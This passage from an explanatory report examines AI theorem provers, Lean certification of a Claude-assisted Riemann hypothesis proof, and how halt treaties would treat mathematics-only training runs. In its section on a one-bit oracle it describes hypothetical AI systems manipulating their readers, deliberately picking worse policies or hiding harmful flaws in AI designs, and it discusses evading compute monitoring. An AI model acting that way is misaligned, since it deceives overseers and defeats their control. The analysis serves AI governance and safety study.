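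Formalising a whole paper requires different skills from proving a stated theorem. The agent has to choose definitions, organise many lemmas and keep a large file consistent for hours or days, much as a programmer would. Aristotle's failure is therefore weak evidence about its skill on single theorems. Ju and colleagues report that it has formalised solutions to other open Erdős problems.

### The Riemann hypothesis

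The most famous Lean proof of 2026 came from a mathematician working with a version of a general model. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and extends it to almost all complex numbers s. The function is zero at the negative even integers. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and many theorems in number theory assume that the hypothesis is true.

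In August, Anthropic had announced a smaller result. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. In a second session, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros in question lie on the predicted line. The previous proven minimum was 41.6%. Claude and another employee then wrote a Lean version of the proof. Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a full proof of the hypothesis.

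On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. That is about 85 times the 200,000 lines that another system, Gauss, needed to formalize the sphere-packing proofs that won a Fields Medal. According to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge developed the proof with an internal version of Claude.

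### What the Lean organisations certified

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement certifying "that both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it.

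The statement had to be checked separately, and the reviewers could compare it with an independent formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported more than a year earlier. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's definition.

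Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks on the proof itself. All 175,187 files compiled, and the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independent checkers accepted a full export of the proof, which contains no executable code and so protects them from anything malicious in the original files. One of the checkers, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof. This matters because, in an earlier case, a single malicious proof could have exploited different bugs in Lean's kernel and in the independent checker nanoda.

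According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), some extra checks were still running on 22 November, including a second pass over the full export with Lean's own kernel. The completed checks had found no errors. They also cover the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not for the wider classes of functions to which mathematicians extend it.

### What nobody can yet explain

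The certificate establishes that the theorem is true but doesn't show why. Alpöge published no proof that a person could read from start to finish, only the Lean files and a four-page note. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarises the note. Alpöge built on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, which uses a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long it had to be.

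He also admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. He took his account of them from a machine-written summary and warned that it might make no sense. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since released a draft guide to the methods. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, was excited by the result but noted that no human yet fully understands the proof.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement historic but noted that the rules predate AI. He said the institute had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize.

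The main unknown in comparing specialised and general systems is how Anthropic trained the model. The company declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Its detailed account of the August result covers the prompts, the copies of Claude and the 31 million tokens they wrote, but not the model's mathematical training. Anthropic may have trained Claude extensively on Lean proofs, rewarding those that Lean accepted, or hardly at all. If the training was extensive, the November proof would owe a lot to specialised training, even though Claude is a general model. The proof also doesn't show what Claude can do alone, because Alpöge chose the approach.

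### Lean as a certificate

The ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August 2026 use Lean in a similar way. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports a stated computing cost of about $2,000 in total, or about $200 per result. This is in the same range as the cost of AlphaProof Nexus's successes, though neither figure includes training.

In September, OpenAI and a pair of mathematicians, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, separately announced results on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Both projects relied on Lean, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. *Formal Conjectures* also cites Boris Alexeev's Lean formalization of a solution to the Hopf problem, a long-standing question about the six-dimensional sphere.

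These certificates mean reviewers don't have to check each step, but they don't show how the model found the argument. In Anthropic's August result and OpenAI's ten results, the model found the argument first and then formalized it. AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean earlier in the process. Gemini plans in ordinary language but corrects its proof after each response from Lean.

### The case for keeping specialised provers

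The best argument for a specialised prover is that a small model can handle many small tasks with little compute. AlphaProof, which has 3 billion parameters, usually stopped work on an unsolved subgoal after only 400 simulations, and agent D stored every answer so that no copy of Gemini had to submit the same subgoal again. AlphaProof can also disprove a false subgoal, which keeps the planner from spending hours trying to prove it.

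Those savings may not justify building a new specialised prover. Translating the problems and training AlphaProof took about 180,000 TPU-days. Figures from Tsoukalas and colleagues imply a price of roughly $2.20 per TPU-hour, which would put the cost above $9 million, although that price may be for a different chip. If the prover saved $200 on each hard problem, it would take nearly 50,000 problems to recover that cost. DeepMind has already spent the money, so it makes sense for DeepMind to use AlphaProof whenever a call costs less than the time it saves. Another developer would have to weigh the same investment against general models that keep improving. NanoProof was far cheaper to train, but it can't solve Olympiad problems.

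The case for symbolic search is stronger. In geometry, Duan and colleagues' program used no neural network. When a field has a fast deduction engine, it would be wasteful to have a large language model reason through every step.

General models also depend on symbolic methods when they write Lean, since they can leave much of the algebra to tactics such as `nlinarith`. Better general models may therefore replace the trained prover while still using the symbolic tools. Tsoukalas and colleagues expect the advantage of their full agent to shrink as language models improve, but they found that advantage only on the hardest problems, where a saving is worth most.

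### When general skill improves theorem proving

In 2020, Polu and Sutskever hoped that progress in theorem proving would bring progress in general reasoning. AlphaProof Nexus's basic agent suggests that general abilities also help with theorem proving. Gemini 3.1 Pro can plan, write code and learn from error messages, and the agent applies these abilities to Lean. Since Lean is a programming language, fixing a broken proof is much like fixing a program that won't compile. The agent's basic loop, in which each session continues from the previous session's file, also comes from a technique for writing software.

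Methods have also moved in both directions. Agents C and D adapt AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves programs by repeatedly changing the best ones so far. AlphaEvolve needs a numerical score for each program, but a partial proof has none, because Lean reports only whether a proof is complete. Gemini 3.0 Flash therefore compares up to seven partial proofs at a time, and each proof's score is an Elo rating, like those used in chess, based on the results.

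The agent then chooses the partial proof with the highest value of

q + 0.2 · √(ΣV) / (v + 1),

where q is its rating on a scale from 0 to 1, v is how often the agent has already chosen it, and ΣV is the total number of choices so far. After 100 choices, a partial proof that the agent has never chosen gets a bonus of 2, and one it has chosen nine times gets 0.2. AlphaProof uses nearly the same formula to choose tactics, and both take it from AlphaZero. A rule for choosing moves in a board game, which AlphaProof had applied to single tactics, thus ended up coordinating copies of a general language model.

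It is harder to say how much of Gemini's skill in Lean comes from general training. Google said in 2025 that it had trained a version of Gemini Deep Think with methods that could use more theorem-proving data. If Gemini 3.1 Pro learned from similar data, the basic agent benefited from research on theorem proving even though it never called AlphaProof. To find out, Google would have to train a copy of the model without any formal proofs and test it on the same nine problems.

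The Riemann proof has revived the question of whether mathematical ability transfers to other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the methods should generalize to anything a program can test, including the improvement of AI itself. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers the possibility that the ability hardly extends beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. The controlled experiments on mathematical training found some transfer to science and programming, but they used much smaller models and mostly easier problems. A better test would compare how Anthropic's model performs on tasks outside mathematics before and after its mathematical training, but only Anthropic could run it.

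## Would a mathematics-only training run count as narrow under a halt agreement?

The most detailed proposal for a halt agreement has no general exemption for narrow systems and does not mention mathematics. It limits the computation used in a training run, whatever the subject. AlphaGeometry's training would fall below the limits, while AlphaProof's would probably exceed them and need special permission. Other proposals treat narrow systems differently from general ones, but their definitions vary, so the same prover can count as narrow under one and general under another.

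### The limits in MIRI's draft

The proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards AI capable of destroying humanity. The draft agreement measures training in floating-point operations, the individual multiplications and additions that a chip performs.

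| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | The developer needs no approval. |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the code, data and expected computation, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. |
| Post-training above 10²³ | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, the general model on which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is built, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so nobody could train a new model of that size.

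Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimizes a model's parameters. They include reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play", so a developer can't avoid the limits by training a model with a proof checker instead of on text. Runs above 10²² operations must also use only techniques on an approved list. A new AlphaProof would need permission for its size, and its training method would have to be on that list.

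It is less clear which ban applies to AlphaProof. The draft defines post-training as any run that follows a model's pretraining, plus any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. AlphaProof's reinforcement learning came after its pretraining, so its limit would be 10²³. But according to the commentary, the lower limit is meant for models created before the agreement, because people already have copies of many of them and inspectors can prevent large modifications but not use. On that reading, only the 10²⁴ limit would apply to a prover built from scratch after the agreement.

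Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they argue that nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they limit computation instead. A harmless purpose would not exempt a developer from the limits, because the draft agreement presumes that any unauthorised run above them is aimed at superintelligence. That presumption would apply to a run on number theory as much as to one on general conversation.

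### Who could make an exception for mathematics?

The draft allows exceptions, called carve-outs, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the coalition's technical body considers safe. A carve-out can let a run exceed 10²⁴ operations under supervision, or make approval the default for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴. Mathematics could qualify as one of the "other activities" if the head of the technical body considered it safe.

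Who can approve a carve-out depends on the version of the treaty. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same numerical limits but a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Under *Article IV*, a carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of the council, which is ten votes if all 15 members vote. No country has a veto, so the ten elected members could approve a large mathematics run even if the United States and China both objected.

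In the version by Scher and colleagues, the council initially consists of those two countries alone. The technical body grants carve-outs, but either country can veto them, so a mathematics project would have to satisfy both. In the website's version, a run below 10²⁴ counts as approved after 30 days without a reply, unless the agency extends the deadline, whereas Scher and colleagues require the inspectors to approve in writing.

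Neither version states whether a carve-out can lift the separate post-training limit of 10²³. The text mentions runs above 10²⁴ and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, but AlphaProof's reinforcement learning might be illegal because it exceeded the post-training limit. A power to permit the larger runs presumably covers the smaller ones too, but a treaty on mathematics training would do better to settle this in advance.

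MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, mentions possible approval for specialised runs "for narrow safety or medical purposes". Its separate rules on research also list scientific discovery among the permitted narrow applications. A developer could cite that permission when applying for a carve-out, but it doesn't raise any limit on training.

### How many operations did AlphaProof use?

Hubert and colleagues report AlphaProof's computation in TPU-days, so comparing it with the limits takes a conversion. They ran the main reinforcement learning on Google's TPU v6e chips. Google Cloud gives this chip a peak rate of 918 trillion operations per second in bf16, a 16-bit number format. At that rate, the main training would come to

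80,000 days × 86,400 seconds × 9.18 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Chips rarely reach their peak rate because they spend much of their time waiting for data. If AlphaProof's chips averaged between 10% and 40% of their peak rate, the main training used between 0.6 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. It would have passed the higher limit of 10²⁴ at about 16%, so it may or may not have broken that limit. There is little doubt that it broke the lower limit of 10²³, because the chips would have passed that at only 1.6% of their peak rate.

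The table applies the same conversion to other parts of the project, assuming the same type of chip throughout.

| Work | TPU-days | At 10% of peak | At 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reinforcement learning | 80,000 | 0.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Translating problems into Lean | 100,000 | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Test-time training, one problem on average | 500 | 0.004 × 10²⁴ | 0.016 × 10²⁴ |
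| Test-time training, all 189 Putnam problems | 94,500 | 0.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

An inspector would also need a rule for deciding where one run ends and another begins, as the last two rows show. Test-time reinforcement learning on a single problem uses about as much computation as the 10²² limit, so it might or might not need approval. But Hubert and colleagues can also pool the variants of many problems and train on them together. If the work on the Putnam test set is treated as one run, it was at least as large as AlphaProof's main training and far exceeded the post-training limit.

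The operation count also depends on the number format. TPU v6e chips can perform 1,836 trillion operations per second with 8-bit integers, twice the 16-bit rate. Scher and colleagues count the total operations in the format used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If AlphaProof's main training had run entirely on 8-bit arithmetic, it would have used 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations even at 10% of the peak rate, which is above the higher limit.

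### Does searching for proofs count as training?

Most of the compute in AlphaProof's main training probably went into searching for proofs, which doesn't itself change the network. If only the compute spent updating the network counts as training, the total is far smaller.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the difference. Training a network takes about six operations per parameter for every token. AlphaProof has 3 billion parameters, and Hubert and colleagues report about a million training steps. Suppose that each step used 4,096 examples, as in the earlier fine-tuning, and that an example had 500 tokens. The updates then took

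6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 500 × 4,096 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.7 × 10²² operations.

The token count is a guess, and the actual number of examples per step may differ. Even so, the result is so far below 10²⁴ that the draft's treatment of the run would depend on which counting rule is used.

| What counts as training | Estimated operations | If the limit is 10²³ | If the limit is 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network updates | about 0.04 × 10²⁴ | allowed with approval | allowed with approval |
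| Updates and proof search | 0.6–2.5 × 10²⁴ | banned | banned if the chips averaged more than 16% of peak |
| Updates, search and translation of problems | 1.4–5.7 × 10²⁴ | banned | banned |

The wording of MIRI's draft suggests that the search should be counted. It covers the whole "computational process" that optimizes the parameters, and gives self-play as an example. In self-play, a program spends much of its computation playing the games it learns from. AlphaProof's search has the same role, because it produces the proofs that the network needs in order to improve.

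AlphaProof discards its failed attempts, but they still affect the training because the matchmaker uses them to choose problems and set search budgets. A developer would therefore be wrong to argue that the computation spent on them optimizes nothing. A rule that counted only successful searches would also be hard to apply, because nobody knows which ones will succeed until they finish.

A stronger reply is that searching for a proof is ordinary use of a finished model. MIRI's draft allows people to keep running existing models, and a mathematician who asks AlphaProof for a proof isn't training it. The search becomes part of training only if somebody later trains on the result. A developer could therefore search for months, store the proofs, and report only the short training run at the end. Polu and colleagues' early form of expert iteration already used separate rounds of searching and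 retraining. To close this gap, an agreement would have to count the search whenever its results go into training, even if the two happen months apart.

Inspectors might also have trouble noticing the search. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, because training needs much faster connections than running a model does. That would hinder AlphaProof's learner, but many actors could search independently and send only the finished proofs, which are small text files, so inspectors would need to know where the proofs went.

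Translating the problems is harder to classify. Most of that work probably consisted of running a version of Gemini to write Lean statements, which doesn't optimize AlphaProof's parameters. MIRI's definition therefore seems to exclude all of it except the fine-tuning of the translator. The introduction to the EU's AI Act, however, counts synthetic data generation towards a model's training computation, along with pretraining and fine-tuning. By that rule, the computation used to produce the translated statements and AlphaProof's own proofs would probably count.

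Whether to count the compute used for generation matters much less for provers trained with GRPO than for AlphaProof. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Since GRPO learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones, nearly every token it generates is used in an update. Leaving out generation would therefore reduce the total by only about a quarter, whereas leaving out AlphaProof's search might reduce its total by more than 90%.

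Test-time reinforcement learning is easier to classify. It counts as training under MIRI's definition because it changes the network's parameters, though a mathematician may see it as a slow way of using the prover. Giving AlphaProof 12 hours of tree search on the same problem would not count as training, because the search leaves the parameters unchanged.

### Proposals that separate narrow systems from general ones

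*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) leaves even less room for a mathematics exception. The proposed treaty would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ operations and require safeguards starting at 10²¹. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include any learned theorem prover, and it does not exempt narrow systems from the ban.

Miotti's second ban, on artificial general intelligence, does depend on breadth. He defines this as human-level performance at many intellectual tasks, "without being constrained to a narrow or specific domain". AlphaProof clearly falls outside that ban, but it could still exceed the limit on computation. His definition of "compute" includes running a model as well as training it, which makes it easier to count the search for proofs toward the limit. But he measures 32-bit operations and doesn't explain how to convert 16-bit ones. If two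 16-bit operations count as one 32-bit operation, the estimate for AlphaProof's main training falls to between 0.3 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁴.

Miotti's treaty also bans possessing and using a system above the limit. DeepSeek-V3 is at about three times that limit, so people would have to give up DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is built on it. Under MIRI's draft, they could keep using the prover, and only further training would be limited.

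PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, explicitly exempts narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, from its proposed halt. It wants to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless developers can guarantee their safety. A system is over this threshold if it has more than 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities.

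AlphaProof would probably be exempt. It has only 3 billion parameters, and its estimated training compute stays below 10²⁵ operations even if translating its problems counts. The capability test applies only to general systems, so AlphaProof would not fail it for being far better than GPT-4 at proving theorems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is also below both numerical limits, but its starting model can hold a conversation and write programs, so a regulator could reasonably call it general and compare its capabilities with GPT-4's.

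PauseAI also wants new training runs above a certain model size, for example 1 billion parameters, to require approval from an international agency. This part of the proposal refers to AI models in general, so AlphaProof might need approval even though the pause itself doesn't target it. The first AlphaGeometry, with 151 million parameters, would not need approval.

Yudkowsky suggested a much stricter exception in a 2023 *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He said that if he could write the laws freely, he might exempt AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as it didn't learn from internet text and training stopped before it began to talk or plan. He added that he would drop the exception at once if it complicated the negotiations.

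The exception doesn't cover mathematics, but its conditions are easy to apply to provers. AlphaGeometry meets them, since it learned only from synthetic geometry and can't hold a conversation. AlphaProof fails the condition on internet text, because its pretraining material, which Hubert and colleagues describe as code and mathematical text, came from "a broad web corpus". It is debatable whether AlphaProof plans, since its search looks many steps ahead but only within a proof. A prover based on a general language model fails the conditions on internet text and conversation.

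### How two existing laws define a general model

The European Union and California have both defined general models in law. Developers may still train the models these laws cover if they meet duties such as documentation and safety reporting, so neither law is a halt. But the definitions show how a halt agreement could identify a narrow system without relying on computation alone.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines presume that a model is general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The presumption fails if the model can perform only a narrow set of tasks competently. The guidelines give the example of a model that transcribes speech, which is not general-purpose even if it produces text and took 10²⁴ operations to train.

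AlphaProof resembles the transcription model. It exceeds the threshold of 10²³ operations and outputs text, although whether Lean tactics count as language is debatable. Its network can only suggest tactics and estimate how long a proof will be, so it would probably count as narrow under the European approach.

The guidelines also cover developers who modify someone else's general-purpose model. As a rule of thumb, they become responsible for a new model only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold is about 10²⁴ operations, ten times what MIRI's draft would allow for post-training.

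California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of the largest AI models, relies more on data and design. To count as a foundation model under the law, a model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to many different tasks. The law's main duties apply to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's upper limit.

AlphaProof would not be a foundation model, since its developers designed it to produce one kind of output, but the general models that now write Lean would be. A specialised prover based on one of those models is a harder case, because its training data was broad but its final design is not. California counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training, towards its limit, so a developer can't make a large general model look small by reporting only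 the last stage of training, on mathematics.

### Four tests for a mathematics run

Together, these texts suggest four criteria that an agreement could use to decide whether a run is narrow: the computation it uses, the data behind the model, the purpose of the training, and the measured abilities of the resulting model. The table applies each criterion to four kinds of system, using MIRI's limits for computation.

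| System | Computation | Data | Purpose | Measured abilities | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | below 10²² | synthetic geometry | geometry proofs | geometry only | narrow, with no approval needed |
| AlphaProof | probably 0.6–2.5 × 10²⁴ | code and mathematical text from the web | Lean proofs | Lean proofs only | narrow in use, but probably too large without a carve-out |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open prover built on a general model | 3 × 10²⁴ for the starting model, much less for the prover training | broad | Lean proofs | strong in Lean; other abilities uncertain | not narrow, though limited further training is allowed |
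| General model with further training in Lean | often above 10²⁴ before the Lean training | broad | one skill among many | broad | not narrow |

AlphaGeometry passes every test. If each of its 100 million training proofs had 1,000 tokens, training on them once would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, and reaching 10²² would take more than 100 passes through the data. The deduction engine that generated the proofs ran on 100,000 ordinary processors for 72 hours. Even at 100 billion operations per second each, that adds only 2.6 × 10²¹ operations, so AlphaGeometry still passes when the production of the data is counted. AlphaGeometry 2 is a less clear case because some of its models are over 20 times as large and started from Gemini models.

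A small Lean prover can also stay below MIRI's lowest limit. NanoProof, the open reconstruction of AlphaProof, trained for 45 hours on four accelerators in its final stage. Even at an H100's constant peak rate, they would have performed fewer than 10²¹ operations. MIRI's draft would therefore allow some mathematics-only training without an exemption, though NanoProof is much weaker than AlphaProof.

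The tests conflict most on AlphaProof. Its purpose and abilities are narrow, but it probably used more computation than MIRI's draft would allow. The data test is inconclusive because the pretraining data, though less varied than a general model's, contain plenty of ordinary English and programming. The network after pretraining was therefore broader than the finished prover. An inspector who tested only the final version would miss that breadth, and a developer could perhaps train the earlier version for something else.

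For AlphaProof, I would give most weight to measured abilities, but only if inspectors could also test intermediate versions. MIRI's draft would allow this, because the technical body can request copies of the model during a monitored run. It can also pause training if the results are worrying. This doesn't solve the problem of predicting abilities in advance, but it would let inspectors check a claim of narrowness before training was complete.

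DeepSeek-Prover-V2 started from a general model whose training exceeds the upper limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Nobody could build a new prover this way under the draft, but a developer could continue training the existing model within the limit on post-training.

That limit leaves room for many rounds of training. In each round of GRPO, the model wrote 8,192 proofs of up to 32,768 tokens each. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so a round takes at most 8 × 10¹⁹ operations for generation and training combined. The developers could run about 125 rounds before they needed approval and about 1,250 before they reached the ban, or more if the proofs were shorter.

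The result of the ability test is less certain for this prover because its performance outside Lean is poorly documented. The smaller prover that Liang and colleagues tested kept most of its skill at ordinary mathematics, so specialised training does not necessarily erase earlier abilities. It would be unsafe to classify DeepSeek's prover as narrow based only on its purpose unless tests showed that it had lost its general abilities.

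**A general model with further training in Lean** is not narrow in its data, purpose or abilities, even if every problem in the new run is mathematical. The developers are adding one more skill to a model that people use for many things. Under MIRI's draft, the model could keep running if it predates the agreement, and the developers could train it on Lean using up to 10²² operations without approval.

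This last allowance matters because training on ordinary-language mathematics can improve other skills, as it did in Huan and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-14B-Base. If that model's answers averaged 10,000 tokens, its reinforcement learning took about 1.3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly an eighth of the amount that would require approval. Nobody has shown the same gains from Lean proofs, but if they occurred in a run of that size, a limit on computation would not reveal them.

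## What could an exemption for mathematics let through?

Knowledge of how to train AI is the most likely thing to get through an exemption for mathematics. A prover that has learned only mathematics is probably not dangerous by itself, but its developers may discover a training method that works equally well on a general model. No halt agreement is in force, so any account of an exemption's effects is an inference from how developers build provers and general models today.

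### The case for an exemption

A person who relies on a powerful AI system usually has to trust its answers, but formal proofs remove much of that need. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a proof. People have to understand that code, but not the proof or the system that found it.

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of safety-critical AI to provide a guarantee with three parts. A *safety specification* defines in mathematical terms which effects are acceptable, a *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification, or at least proves an upper bound on the probability that it fails. Such proofs take a lot of expert labour, which they suggest automating with an AI agent that interacts only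 with a proof assistant and can only add to a library of formal facts. The agent would read only mathematics and computer science. They argue that it would therefore know little about the outside world and have little scope for seeking power.

The plan for building the agent starts with a general model, though the agent itself may be narrow. An existing AI system would index the whole literature, and language models would extract and formalize its statements. Reinforcement learning would then train the translator and the prover together. AlphaProof depended on Gemini similarly. An exemption that covered only the prover's own training would not settle who may run the general model that supplies its problems.

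Verified software is the main practical benefit. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C into Rust, with a proof that both versions do the same thing and that the new one lacks certain security flaws. They also propose AI chips that provably work only in one place or for a limited time, which could help enforce a halt. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft agreement, expect inspectors to need physical access to chips at first, because owners could probably get around current remote monitoring.

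A proof about the physical world is only as good as the world model behind it. Suppose the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A system that provably stays safe for n steps in the model then stays safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this guarantees only about 37%. Software is easier because its surroundings are mostly other software, but someone still has to write the right specification.

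### A system that outputs one bit

The most extreme version of a proof-only system comes from Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue on the website Arbital. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm. She seals it in a chamber on the Moon, and he replies that it could manipulate the people who read its answers. She then limits the answers to a few bits and proposes asking which of two policies is better, and he replies that a hostile system could choose the worse one.

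Alice finally proposes that people choose a theorem in advance, stated in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. The AI searches for a proof and passes it to a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier. Bob accepts that this might be safe. The AI can't pass off a false theorem as true, so it can only influence people by withholding a proof.

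Bob now objects that the system is useless. When Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, he asks how the answer would save the world. He says AI safety researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems they want, and rarely have one that only needs proving. He guesses that the machine could have advanced some fields of mathematics by decades, but his own by only a week or a month. If Alice also let the AI suggest theorems, it might hide a harmful flaw in a proposed design for other AI systems.

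This objection is weaker under a halt. Bob wants an achievement that protects the world from other dangerous AI, but a working halt agreement would already provide that protection. The benefits of an exemption would then only have to outweigh its own risks, and decades of progress in mathematics could be enough to do that.

The safety argument is weaker too, because real provers output far more than the verifier's one-bit verdict. DeepMind published AlphaProof's complete Olympiad proofs, and mathematicians studied how they worked. A prover that produces verified software must output the program as well as the proof. People who learn from a proof or run a program are therefore exposed to more than the verdict.

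### Published training methods

DeepSeek first used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics, and a year later used it to train R1, its general reasoning model. To reuse a published method like this outside mathematics, developers need a general model, problems from other subjects with a suitable reward, and computing power for training. Anyone can already download strong general models, so computing power is the main thing a halt could restrict.

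Training an existing model with reinforcement learning can take fairly little computation. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 1.6 × 10²² operations. Under MIRI's draft, a run of that size on an existing model would need approval, but a run half that size could use any technique without approval. A limit on computation alone would therefore not stop people from applying a new method to existing general models.

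Many methods would be of little use outside mathematics. DeepSeek's attempt to use tree search in a general model failed partly because ordinary reasoning has no equivalent of Lean to check each step.

### Trained weights

The risk from releasing a prover's weights depends on what the prover started from. If it started from a general model, recipients get that model's broad knowledge along with the new skill in Lean, and could extend that knowledge with a modest amount of further training. But if the general model's weights are public, they could already do this without the prover, so the exemption would add only what the proof training taught. There is little evidence that training on Lean proofs improves other abilities.

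A prover trained from scratch is less useful to a developer who wants a general model. To turn AlphaProof's network into one, the developer would have to supply general text and enough computation to train on it, which is most of what a new model needs anyway. No published experiment has tried this, so starting from the prover might help more than it seems.

It is easier to leave the prover unchanged and let a general model call it. This requires no training, only the prover's weights, a capable general model and the computation to run both. AlphaProof Nexus works this way, and AlphaProof mainly helped there by making some hard problems cheaper to solve.

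### Results and proof tools

Mathematical results could also help AI research directly. For example, a theorem might show that a way of training a network with less compute still reaches a good solution. Researchers would have to notice the theorem, turn it into an algorithm and test it on a general model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry reports that many ideas work in small experiments but fail at larger scale. A ban on large training runs would therefore make it harder to find out which theorems lead to methods that work at scale.

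Bob's objection also applies to AI developers. If they seldom know which theorem they need, a machine that proves theorems on request won't speed them up much. The lack of well-posed questions, which makes a prover less useful for safety research, probably makes it less dangerous too.

Proof tools are a greater concern because they can supply rewards for training general models. A prover that could quickly show whether a program meets its specification would provide a stricter training signal for programming than ordinary tests do. Developers could also train a general model on the finished proofs. Either way, they would still need the general model and the computation to train it.

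### What MIRI's draft does about research

MIRI's draft restricts research because better algorithms would make any limit on computation less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train, the draft's upper limit, would take 10²² in a little over four years and could be trained without approval. In a December 2025 post, MIRI raised the possibility that the factor is about 60 for catching up with existing models, which would shorten the four years to about 14 months.

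Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. The coalition's technical body classifies this research as *controlled* or *banned*. It monitors controlled research. Banned research is illegal throughout the coalition, as is funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on specific applications, including scientific discovery, remains unrestricted if it doesn't advance general abilities.

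The article doesn't mention mathematics or theorem proving. What matters is the effect of the research, so different kinds of work on provers would probably get different treatment:

| Work | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems with an existing prover | free | It is scientific discovery. |
| Translating mathematics into Lean | free | It improves a library. |
| Training a new prover with known methods | free as research | Only the limits on training apply. |
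| Inventing a more efficient reinforcement learning algorithm | restricted if it would greatly improve general models | The article covers better methods for training them. |
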